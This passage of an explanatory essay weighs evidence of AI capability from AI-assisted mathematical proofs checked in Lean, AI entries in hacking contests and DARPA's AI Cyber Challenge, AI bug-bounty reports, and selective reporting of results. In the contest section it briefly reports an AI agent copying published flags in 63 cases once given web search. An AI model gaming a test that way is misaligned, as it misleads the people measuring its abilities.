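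OpenAI says its system generated the mathematical arguments. OpenAI staff prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote the Lean versions. OpenAI had not published the prompts, which Willison wanted to see, so outsiders could not judge how much guidance they contained.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within 24 hours. The two models seem to have found basically the same argument only for the question about convex bodies. The different arguments make it unlikely that Fable had picked up OpenAI's proofs, and they suggest that the prompts weren't the main reason the models succeeded. However, Alpöge already knew that a language model could solve each problem, while OpenAI had to find that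 out by trying, and sometimes failing.

Outsiders can't easily tell how difficult such problems were. One commenter, whom thezvi quotes as an insider, found AI results in other people's fields alarming but joked that in the commenter's own field the AI had merely beaten "dan", the only person to have seriously tried the problem in the last decade. Some of the ten had clearly received more attention. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the August results "a big deal" after complaining in February that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual AI result.

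### The results of autumn 2026

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed in September, and on 6 October the company released hundreds of results. Later that month its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves that spread out can come together again and form a sharp peak. Christopher Sogge conjectured in 1991 that this focusing is brief, so a wave averaged over a short time is much smoother than it may be at its worst instant.

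OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof to 18 October and the Lean version to the next day. The result implies two other central conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn through every direction. Mathematicians had settled its three-dimensional case only in 2025.

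#### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many lie below any number $x$. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a rule about a related function, the zeta function. If the rule holds, the estimate's error stays below $\frac{1}{8\pi}\sqrt{x}\,\ln x$ for all but small $x$. For the roughly 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million.

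On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof that came from work with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, and there is no paper for people to read. Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes a description of that attempt as an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The day after the release the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) The statement followed four criteria that KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) traces to a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, published nine days earlier:

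1. The formal statement has to be right. As with the Jacobian conjecture, a vetted statement (here in Mathlib) existed before the proof did.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people built it and got the same output file.
3. The code has to prove that statement and no other. Two separate tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found an exact match.
4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's own kernel accepted it, and so did several independent checkers in different programming languages. They worked from an inert export, which any malicious code in the original files could not affect.

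This answers most of the worries about Lean raised by July's kernel bug. Claude wrote one of the checkers, con-leche, according to *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. That is less of a concern because con-leche was not the only checker, and because it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

A specialist contributed much more here than in the August results. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes Alpöge's account. Alpöge began with an easier setting, then steered the work toward another in which two ideas seemed likely to combine. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument. This is stronger evidence of what a strong mathematician can do with Claude than of what Claude can do alone. The announcement came one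 day after Anthropic went public. Alpöge admitted that the timing was bad but denied a commercial motive.

People may have been close to a proof without AI. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a 900-page draft with other mathematicians months earlier, and that they are still working through it. If the draft holds up, the AI-assisted proof will have come first by a fairly small margin, but few people expected either proof this year. Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

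The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the one mathematical result "named, in advance, as the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The best-known earlier mention, in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), is a thought experiment about an AI that turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem. Bostrom uses the hypothesis as an example of a harmless-sounding goal, so it is a stretch to read the passage as a prediction about which results would come shortly before dangerous AI.

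#### VP ≠ VNP

Three days later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. It compares two ways of boiling a square table of numbers down to a single number. For both, pick one entry from each row without using any column twice, multiply the entries together, and add up the products from every possible choice. The permanent is the plain sum. The determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. For a table with two rows,

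$$\text{permanent} = ad + bc, \qquad \text{determinant} = ad - bc.$$

A table with 20 rows has about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ such products. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let a computer find the determinant in a few thousand steps. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows, $n$.

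The August results had already moved this question a little. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, was most excited by a proof that the permanent needs at least about $n^2 \log\log n$ operations, barely more than the number of entries in the table. Anthropic's November result raises the minimum to

$$2^{c(\log_2 n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log_2 n)^{1/3}}$$

for some constant $c$. The exponent on the right grows without limit, so the expression eventually overtakes every fixed power of $n$. But it grows slowly, and going from 256 rows to $2^{64}$ rows only doubles it. OpenAI's version has $5/4$ in place of $4/3$ and is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about $2^n$ operations, so the true cost could still be far higher than either minimum.

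Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks the result in its title as the most important of the year in its field, for now. The post explains that the result does not settle the more famous P versus NP question, which asks whether problems with easily checked answers are always easy to solve, because ordinary computers can do many things that additions and multiplications alone cannot. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) raised his estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%.

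Anthropic says that an internal research version of Claude found a proof that VP ≠ VNP, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean code, while its researchers helped with the presentation. Faisal (2026) points out in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that no human mathematician had checked the proof when it came out.

#### Two problems in optimization

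On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to two open problems in linear programming, which means finding the best plan under limits such as budgets and capacities. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). The possible plans form a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides, usually in many dimensions, and a best plan sits at one of its corners.

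The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short path along the edges joins any two corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. OpenAI's models disproved it, and the Lean proof checker verified the disproof. The simplex method moves from corner to corner along edges, so the disproof means that on some polytopes it must take far too many steps from some starting points, whatever rule it uses to choose its direction.

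The other problem was to find a strongly polynomial algorithm, which is an efficient algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Steve Smale included this problem in a 1998 list for the coming century. OpenAI's models found such an algorithm. Showing that it never takes too long requires a proof, because running it on examples can only show that it works in those cases.

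### Counterexamples, Lean proofs and expert reading

The Jacobian counterexample is the easiest of these results to trust, because readers can check it without knowing how the model found it. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture was harder to check. The conjecture concerned what happens as the number of points grows without limit, so no single arrangement could refute it. OpenAI's model had to describe an infinite family of arrangements and prove that they contain enough pairs of points one unit apart, and experts had to check the proof.

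Lean can check proofs that are far too long to read, but the quality of the check varies. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement was vetted before the proof existed, and several independent checkers verified the proof. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but their proofs had weaker checks. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models, rather than a mechanical check, compared its Lean proof with the printed one. Both companies may well be right about the full result.

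Lean verification also doesn't show that a result is new. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in early September 2026, describes how Claude spent 11 days writing 13 million lines of Lean to prove a theorem that Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. The formalization is nearly as long as the Riemann proof.

OpenAI's models also produced a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that for certain puzzles it is extremely hard to tell whether nearly all of the constraints can hold at once or almost none can. Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent weeks doing almost nothing but trying to understand the proof. Her helpers included Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the title of Moshkovitz's talk on 30 October as "The Unique Games Conjecture – Proved (!!?)".

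Readers can apply the ideas in the unit distance proof to other problems. Within days of its announcement, mathematicians were solving some of these with related techniques. Nobody can do that yet with the Riemann proof, although it is probably the more certain of the two. Someone who wants early warning of automated AI research faces a similar choice between confirming a result quickly and waiting to understand it. Lean can confirm a result in a day, but learning which abilities produced it may take months.

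### Known tools or new ideas

*On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) gives the background to one August result. Henry Yuen worked on repeated quantum games for a couple of years as a graduate student and proved in 2016 that the chance of winning every copy shrinks at a polynomial rate. Whether it shrinks exponentially remained open. A month before OpenAI's announcement, Yuen tried GPT-5.5 on that question without much progress.

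OpenAI's proof starts where Yuen's paper left off. According to the longer version of these comments that thezvi reprints, Yuen thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know the techniques it uses to get further "in some collective fashion". This sounds like recombining known techniques, but Yuen also describes a "leap of intuition" at the key step and could not see why anyone would have thought to try it. OpenAI's account of the model's reasoning did not explain this either.

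Roman Sauer had a similar experience with the October release. OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart" both used one of his favorite tricks, replacing a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses, Sauer still calls the solutions "deeply creative". He repeats the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and use them again and again, which suggests that reusing a known tool in an unexpected place is ordinary mathematical creativity.

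The proofs of VP ≠ VNP also rely on old tools. Both end with diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed a research program, Geometric Complexity Theory, to attack this problem with algebraic geometry and representation theory. Anthropic's proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry. Specialists already had the tools it uses but had not combined them in this way.

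The clearest testimony that AI produced new ideas comes from a human-written paper. On 23 November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network, and it makes no random choices. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades, and Moshkovitz spent about two years on the problem. Khanna and colleagues write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", which they identify as GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they verified and simplified the work. They had little to gain by crediting the AI. Their statement establishes where the ideas came from, though parts of those ideas may still turn out to be familiar to specialists in other areas.

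The unit distance result is the best example of a new connection. Algebraic number theory is an old subject and the conjecture was 80 years old, but nobody had successfully connected them. In 2025, Patel was puzzled by the absence of discoveries much like this one.

In March Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution should require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The 17-million-line proof presumably contains at least one of these, but it is too early to say which.

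## Hacking contests and the search for software flaws

Judging whether a proof contains a new idea can take months. A hacking contest ranks its entrants by the end of a weekend, but the ranking shows only who got furthest on the same problems in the same time.

In capture the flag (CTF), the most common format, organizers hide secret text, the flag, behind each flaw they plant in a program. A team that breaks a program can read its flag and submit it for points. Many contests lower a challenge's value as more teams solve it, so the hardest may end up worth ten times as much as the easiest. In the attack-and-defense version, teams run the flawed programs and have to repair their own copies while breaking into everyone else's. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* describes how finalists at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, can see and copy each other's repairs, which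 has led some teams to hide traps in theirs.

A good contest result is hard to fake, mainly because the challenges are new and no model can have seen their solutions in training. In CTFusion, a study described in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026), AI agents solved 14.4% of a set of old, public challenges but only 6.3% of the unreleased ones in five live contests. When the researchers gave one agent web search, its score on the old set nearly doubled, and the logs contained 63 cases of it copying a published flag.

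Live contests also make results easier to compare, because all entrants have the same time limit, and Anthropic notes that a few days is too short to update or improve a model. The organizers keep the score, so entrants can't leave out the challenges they failed. They can still choose not to report a whole contest that went badly, and outsiders can rarely see how much a team's human members contributed.

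### AI entries in 2025

Anthropic entered Claude in seven contests in the first half of 2025 and published all the results, including those from two contests in which Claude solved nothing.

| Contest | Claude's rank | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Regional student defense contest, qualifier (February) | 10th of 28 | No fixed set |
| picoCTF, for students (March) | 297th of 10,460 | 32 of 41 |
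| Hack The Box, AI against humans (March) | 30th of 161 | 19 of 20 |
| Regional student defense contest, final (March) | 6th of 9 | No fixed set |
| PlaidCTF, for experts (April) | No rank given | 0 |
| DEF CON qualifier, for experts (April) | No rank given | 0 |
| Airbnb's contest for technology companies (June) | 39th of about 180 | 15 of 30 |

Claude had little human help during the events. According to Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers*, staff mostly stepped in when Claude needed software installed. The researcher in charge of the Hack The Box entry was moving to a new apartment, started the entry 32 minutes late, and went back to carrying boxes while Claude worked. In the defense contests, where students protect a network from live attackers, Claude's task was slightly easier than the students'. The attackers were less aggressive toward Claude in the qualifier,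 and in the final it had no physical devices, such as security cameras, to defend.

The Airbnb contest is the most informative of the seven. Claude solved 13 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but only two more over the next two days. As of June 2025, it could not use the extra time as well as the people on the other teams did. Some of its failures were also very unlike human ones. In the regional final, one server showed every visitor an animated aquarium made of text characters. The animation filled Claude's context window, and Claude lost track of the fact that it was trying to log in.

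Percentage rankings from these contests depend on who counts as a competitor. Shapira reports that 403 teams registered for the Hack The Box event and 158 solved at least one challenge. The best AI entry, Alias Robotics' agent CAI, came 20th, which puts it in the top 5% of registered teams but only the top 13% of those 158.

The choice of contest matters even more. In Cyber Apocalypse, a larger and more varied event, CAI solved 20 of 62 challenges and ranked 859th. The abstract of *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a paper by CAI's developers, lists Cyber Apocalypse among the prestigious contests that CAI "systematically conquered". It gives the number of teams (8,129) but not CAI's rank.

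Humans did most of their work before the competition started. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports that CAI's team spent about 500 hours building its system, while another entrant, Imperturbable, spent 17 hours refining prompts for existing models. Imperturbable finished 33rd in the Hack The Box event, only 13 places behind CAI, so most of the agents' ability seems to have come from the underlying models.

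By November CAI had won NeuroGrid, a Hack The Box event for AI agents, with 41 of 45 flags. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca (2025), who came fifth, describes a purely supervisory role of launching the agents, noticing when they stopped, and encouraging them to try something else when they gave up. Anthropic's researcher did much the same in the work on AES. Hack The Box also compared human-only teams with teams that used AI on the same 36 challenges. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the AI-assisted teams were much faster, but the only team to solve all 36 was human-only, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

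### The contests of 2026

A few months later, 16 of 688 teams solved every challenge at BSidesSF 2026, a contest of easy to medium difficulty in San Francisco. Only one team had come close the year before. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that the top ten teams had automated the whole process. The consultant who wrote it had come fifth in 2025 playing alone, and estimated that they would have come about 75th in 2026 without AI. The consultant's agent solved nearly all the challenges with the prompt "solve this CTF challenge keeping track of progress" and occasional steering. The winning team ran several models on each challenge in parallel, while another model passed findings between them and prompted any that got stuck.

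The same thing happened at picoCTF. The top 50 teams all finished with identical scores in 2026, and the median time before somebody solved a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes to 5. In *Skill or Shortcut?* (2026), Kearns, Jones and colleagues consider AI the most plausible cause, although their data does not show which competitors used it.

Contest rankings are a less reliable measure of AI against people now that many of the people use AI. Hack The Box found declared AI agents on 17 of the top 25 teams in its main 2026 contest. The organizers of BYUCTF, a university contest, had to disqualify 65 teams for cheating before they could name a top ten (*We Had to Ban 65 CTF Teams to Get a Top 10*). LakeCTF in Switzerland banned language models entirely (EPFL, 2026). *The CTF scene is dead* (2026), an essay by a former member of one of the world's top teams, argues that open contests have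 become "pay-to-win" because teams that can afford more model usage finish sooner.

In two contests, AI competed as a separate entry and finished behind strong human teams. In April 2026, a team of up to 32 Claude agents came 7th of 11 in the final of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, against ten student teams of eight. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees gave the agents little help. The comparison was a bit uneven, because two of the professional attackers concentrated on the AI team while their colleagues attacked the students. Those two relied heavily on Claude Code, which kept attacking the Claude team while they were out at lunch.

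In July an autonomous agent took part as a guest in the final of Codegate in Seoul, a hacking contest that had drawn more than 3,300 entrants from 88 countries. The agent was a joint project of the contest's organizers and KAIST, a South Korean university, according to The Korea Times' *Mind against machine* (2026). It came 18th in the general division, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026). The same article reports that the winners were decided by how teams combined several AI models. The agent therefore lost to people who were using AI, so its rank is weaker evidence of a human advantage than the headline, "not yet surpassing people", suggests.

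AI was slower to succeed in the hardest contests. In April, Include Security still judged that AI could not solve most DEF CON challenges by itself. But organizers were already adapting their challenges to the models. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), an entrant's account of one April final, describes a large effort to write challenges that Claude could not easily solve.

That judgment from April may no longer hold. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network the UK's AI Security Institute had ever built. A practice network has no rival teams, so this doesn't show where the models would place at DEF CON, but less than 20 months earlier Claude had failed every challenge in the DEF CON qualifier.

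### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest between fully automated hacking systems in 2016. Those systems used no language models and worked on small programs written for the contest. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software. Teams built systems to find flaws, prove that they existed and repair them. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, the rules prohibited human interaction, and a semifinal cut 42 competitors to seven. Each finalist then received $2 million and had a year to improve its system.

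In the final, the systems searched 54 million lines of code in which the organizers had planted 63 flaws. They found 54 of the flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). These totals combine the results of seven systems, so no single system did better. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% found and 25% repaired.

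The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. The maintainers of one C project found and fixed one of these flaws at about the same time. The teams supplied 11 fixes for these flaws, all in Java, including three without showing that the flaw could be triggered.

DARPA gives the average cost as about $152 per task, which its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* specifies as a successful task, such as a proof that a flaw exists or a working repair. The seven systems spent about $359,000 on computing in the final, only $82,000 of it on language models. The rest paid for ordinary computing, so the result is evidence about models combined with older tools. The $152 excludes the cost of building the systems. DARPA's grants to the finalists alone came to $14 million, about 39 times what the systems spent in the final.

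Someone wrote each of the 63 planted flaws and knows that it can be found, so the nine that every system missed count as failures. The real flaws are fully novel results, but nobody knows how many there are in the 54 million lines, so the 18 that the systems found could be most of them or a tiny fraction.

### Bug bounties and Claude Mythos Preview

Outside contests, many companies pay a bounty to anyone who reports a real flaw in their software. Because they pay for the reports they accept, they have good reason to reject any that are wrong, already known or harmless. Axios reported that in the summer of 2025 Xbow, an automated system from a startup of the same name, became the first such system to top the global leaderboard of HackerOne, a large bounty platform. This is good evidence that many of Xbow's reports were real. It is weaker evidence that Xbow was better than the best human bounty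 hunters, because the ranking depends partly on the number of reports, and software can search far more targets than a person can.

In April 2026 Anthropic made larger claims for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later produced the attacks on HAWK and AES. *AI Pentesting Agents* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the model found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's announcement says the instructions were a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." It also says that engineers without formal security training asked the model to look for flaws that let an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and had a complete, working attack by the next morning. Anthropic limited access to a small group of trusted organizations because the model might help malicious hackers.

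The OpenBSD flaw is clearly a novel result, but it is less certain how difficult it was to find. It may have survived that long because it is subtle or because few people looked at that piece of code. The same uncertainty applies to the cipher LEA. Because the release was restricted, most outside researchers could not repeat the search with the same model. They could check the flaw once it was public, but not how many programs the model had searched without finding anything.

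### Maintainers as the check

Most of this checking falls to maintainers, the people who look after a piece of software and decide whether a reported flaw is real. They are often volunteers, and disproving a false report takes them far longer than it takes an AI model to write one.

AI-generated security reports were an especially serious problem for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In July 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about a fifth of that year's security reports were AI-generated junk, and that only about one report in twenty described a real vulnerability. Curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit junk reports.

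By contrast, 15 of the 36 flaws that curl had confirmed and disclosed in 2026 by 24 June had some link to AI. However, in 14 of these cases, the credit names the finder's employer, an AI security company, without describing how the finder used AI. Curl also rated 12 of the 15 as low in severity, compared with 10 of the other 21.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has been more enthusiastic. In March 2026 it publicly agreed that flaws AI had found in Firefox were serious. By early August, 37 of the year's Firefox flaws had an AI credit, and 32 of those credits named a particular AI system or method. Mozilla's endorsement is stronger evidence than an AI company's own announcement, because admitting to serious flaws in its browser is embarrassing, and Mozilla could have dismissed the reports if they were wrong.

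The experiences of curl and Mozilla are compatible because in 2025 anyone could paste code into a chatbot and submit whatever it produced, while a careful team tests each suspected flaw before reporting it. A project's public list includes only accepted reports, so it shows that AI can find real flaws but not how often it is wrong. To show the error rate, maintainers would also have to publish the rejected reports and know which ones came from AI.

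### Problems that somebody already knows are solvable

Whoever writes a contest challenge normally has a solution before the contest starts, so entrants have good reason to keep trying. The person encouraging the agents to continue at NeuroGrid could be sure that an answer existed, while Anthropic's researcher had no such assurance about AES.

Contests also simplify the search for flaws in other ways. Include Security, a firm that tests clients' systems, points out that a typical challenge is a small, self-contained program with one goal and instant feedback on whether an attempt worked. In a professional test, the system may have millions of lines of code and many separate flaws, and an apparent flaw may be something the owner intended. The firm adds that many successful AI searches for real flaws work by making the problem more like a contest, with someone narrowing the search to a small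 area and describing past flaws of the kind to look for.

Part of the difficulty is noticing that something is wrong. Shapira cites BountyBench, a test built from 40 real flaws that had earned bounties. The best agent found 12.5% of them unaided. When agents knew what the flaw was, the best at exploiting flaws succeeded on 67.5% and the best at fixing them succeeded on 90%. These figures come from older models and have probably risen since, but the gap between them is large.

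A contest win is still evidence of some skills that AI research needs. The winning systems wrote and ran code, used unfamiliar tools, abandoned approaches that failed and shared what they learned across many agents. Contests test these skills under time pressure and on new material, which few benchmarks do. They don't test whether a system can choose a worthwhile problem or recognize when to stop.

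Searching real software for flaws is closer to research than a hacking contest is, because nobody has planted an answer to find. Even so, a large, old program almost certainly contains some flaw, and a system that finds one can usually demonstrate it within minutes. By contrast, a researcher's idea for training a better model may be bad, and finding that out may take an expensive experiment.

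## How to correct for selective reporting and human help

OpenAI introduced its ten August results as "a selection" but didn't say how many problems its model had tried, which Willison (2026) pointed out the same day. In *OEIS Open*, a paper on a benchmark of unsolved conjectures about number sequences, Adamczewski (2026) complains that announcements of this kind don't disclose all the problems attempted or make clear how much people guided the model. Without this information, readers can't calculate the model's success rate or tell how much of a result was its own work.

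### How much a single success is worth

If a system has the same probability $p$ of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

Imagine a strong system that solves a fifth of the problems it tries ($p = 0.2$) and a weak one that solves one in a thousand ($p = 0.001$). A company announces a success, and a reader wants to know which kind of system it has. By Bayes' rule, the reader should multiply the odds in favor of the strong system by the ratio of the two systems' chances of producing that announcement. For ten attempts, the ratio is

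$$\frac{1-0.8^{10}}{1-0.999^{10}} \approx \frac{0.893}{0.00996} \approx 90.$$

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real model. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of attempts. The last column shows how the evidence changes if the company also discloses that all the other attempts failed.

| Attempts | Strong system's chance of at least one success | Weak system's chance | Evidence from "at least one success" | Evidence from "exactly one success" |
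|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 1% | 90 to 1 for strong | 27 to 1 for strong |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 9.5% | 10.5 to 1 for strong | 18 million to 1 for weak |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 to 1 for strong | About $10^{94}$ to 1 for weak |

A reader who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the system is the strong one should raise that to 91% after learning that it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If it succeeded at least once in a thousand attempts, the reader should raise the estimate only to 15%, because the weak system would probably have done so too. If the full count is known and the system solved exactly one problem in a thousand attempts, it is almost certainly not strong, because a strong system would have solved about 200.

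Readers usually don't know how many attempts were made. If ten and a thousand attempts seem equally likely, the right multiplier is about 3, so even a moderate suspicion of many hidden failures removes most of the evidence.

Neither of the formula's assumptions quite holds, because real problems vary in difficulty and a model that fails on one today will probably fail on it again tomorrow. Luck is also a poor explanation for the hardest results. If a weak system had a one-in-a-billion chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a thousand attempts would raise that to only one in a million. So even without attempt counts, there is little doubt that models can sometimes produce the hardest reported results. It is much less clear how often they can, which matters to a company that wants AI to replace its researchers, because it has to pay for the failures as well.

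Separate reports may not be independent either. Scientific American describes two teams that put the same question about unclonable encryption, a specialized topic in quantum cryptography, to the same model through different workflows. They got their results at nearly the same time, but counting them as two discoveries would partly count one model's ability twice.

### Counting the failures

Outsiders can only guess how many conjectures OpenAI's model tried. One commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI guessed that it had solved at most 1% to 5% of them before the August announcement. At that rate, ten solutions would mean at least 200 to 1,000 attempts. If each failure cost as much as the average success, about $200, the whole effort cost at least $40,000 to $200,000, rather than the $2,000 for the successes alone. The commenter also noted that nine of Thomas Bloom's ten favorite Erdős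 problems were still open, though OpenAI had probably tried all ten.

Failures usually cost more than successes, because a model that finds no proof keeps going until it reaches a limit. Adamczewski gave Claude Opus 4.8 up to $50 for each of 492 conjectures, and it settled 147 of them at an average cost of about $10. If the other 345 each used the full $50, the true price of a solution was

$$\frac{147 \times \$10 + 345 \times \$50}{147} \approx \$127.$$

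It isn't obvious what should count as an attempt. In *AI grinding*, Olejnik describes using AI to look for errors in published cryptography, in one case finding a fatal flaw in an encryption scheme on the first day. Ideas were easy to get but most of them were bad, so the hard part was getting rid of them. Bad ideas that a system rejects itself use only computing time, but those it presents as successes are a much greater burden because a person has to refute them.

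Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report both kinds of failure. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia put forward 212 answers as potentially correct and produced nothing usable for the rest. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of the answers and found 137 of those fundamentally flawed. Reporting only the number of unsolved problems would have left out most of the checking that Aletheia's answers required.

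### What a generic prompt can hide

People can help at six stages: choosing the problem, building tools, prompting, supplying ideas, checking and writing. A prompt with no mathematics in it is evidence about only some of these stages. According to one announcement that METR quotes, Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. He did this months before the full proof. The work raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

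METR's warning about hidden expertise also applies to another of its examples, the company Hiverge's speed record for training a small image classifier. Hiverge declared afterwards that "domain expertise is no longer a prerequisite for breakthrough results." But the record came in a public competition, where other people had already turned "train faster" into a problem that a machine could score, with a fixed accuracy target and an exact way to time each entry. Expertise can also enter through training, for instance if a company has paid specialists to write practice problems in the same field, and their help would not be visible in the final prompt.

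Choosing the problem can take a lot of human judgment and can also involve selection, as it did for an arithmetic geometry paper described in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). Aletheia produced all of the paper's mathematical content, but the question came from earlier work by Tony Feng and two other mathematicians, who had worked out some cases by hand. They put one family of cases into an internal test, watched successive models get closer to the known answer, and only then gave Aletheia the general question. Feng and colleagues say that this paper and two others came from a wider testing effort in which the models made no progress by themselves on most problems. They also think that having a feel for what the models can do may be important for finding successes.

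When a system searches automatically, much of the human effort moves from prompting to building tools. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026), a survey of AI-assisted results in information theory, points out that someone has to design the search space and the program that scores candidates. A researcher may then send very few messages because the instructions are already in the software.

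The main idea sometimes comes from the model and the details from people, rather than the reverse. In another project that Feng and colleagues describe, Aletheia supplied the overall strategy for proving a set of inequalities, and two mathematicians worked out the details. In some places they kept only the statements that the model had suggested and found their own proofs, so calling them "checkers" would understate their work.

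One way to limit human help is to have independent testers run the model. In the first round of First Proof, anyone could submit AI answers to the ten problems, and nobody could verify that the systems had worked alone. According to Nature, the organizers ran the models themselves in the second round and had 30 mathematicians vet the answers. This rules out hints during the test, but it doesn't remove expertise that went into training, and the organizers still chose the problems.

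### Published schemes for assigning credit

Terence Tao's public wiki on AI and the Erdős problems separates problems that AI solved from those where it found an existing solution or translated a known proof into Lean. Feng and colleagues divide their own Erdős results in a similar way:

- an autonomous resolution, where AI found the first known solution
- a partial solution, where it answered one part of a problem with several parts
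- an independent rediscovery, where a solution later turned up in the literature
- a literature identification, where it found the existing solution itself

For mathematics in general, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* proposes two scales, modeled on the levels used for self-driving cars. The first rates autonomy as primarily human, human–AI collaboration, or essentially autonomous. If a conversation with AI only inspires a person to have the key idea, the result still counts as primarily human. The second rates significance from 0 (suitable as an exercise) to 4 (a landmark). Separate scales prevent the common mistake of confusing autonomy with significance, since a system can solve a trivial problem entirely by itself. Feng and colleagues also publish interaction cards, which list what the person asked and what the model returned at each step.

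Tian and Narayanan go further and grade each stage separately:

| Stage | Levels |
|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | F-0: a person supplies it. F-1: AI changes it in an important way. F-2: AI proposes it. |
| Finding the solution | S-0: a direct prompt. S-1: a long exchange. S-2: an automated search or team of agents. |
| Checking the reasoning | A-0: nobody has checked all of it. A-1: the authors have. A-2: an independent expert has. A-3: a proof assistant such as Lean has. |
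| Checking computations | N-0: none needed. N-1: ordinary numerical evidence. N-2: a rigorous certificate. N-3: a certificate that someone reran independently or verified formally. |
| Writing | T-0: mostly AI. T-1: authors revise an AI draft. T-2: people lead. |

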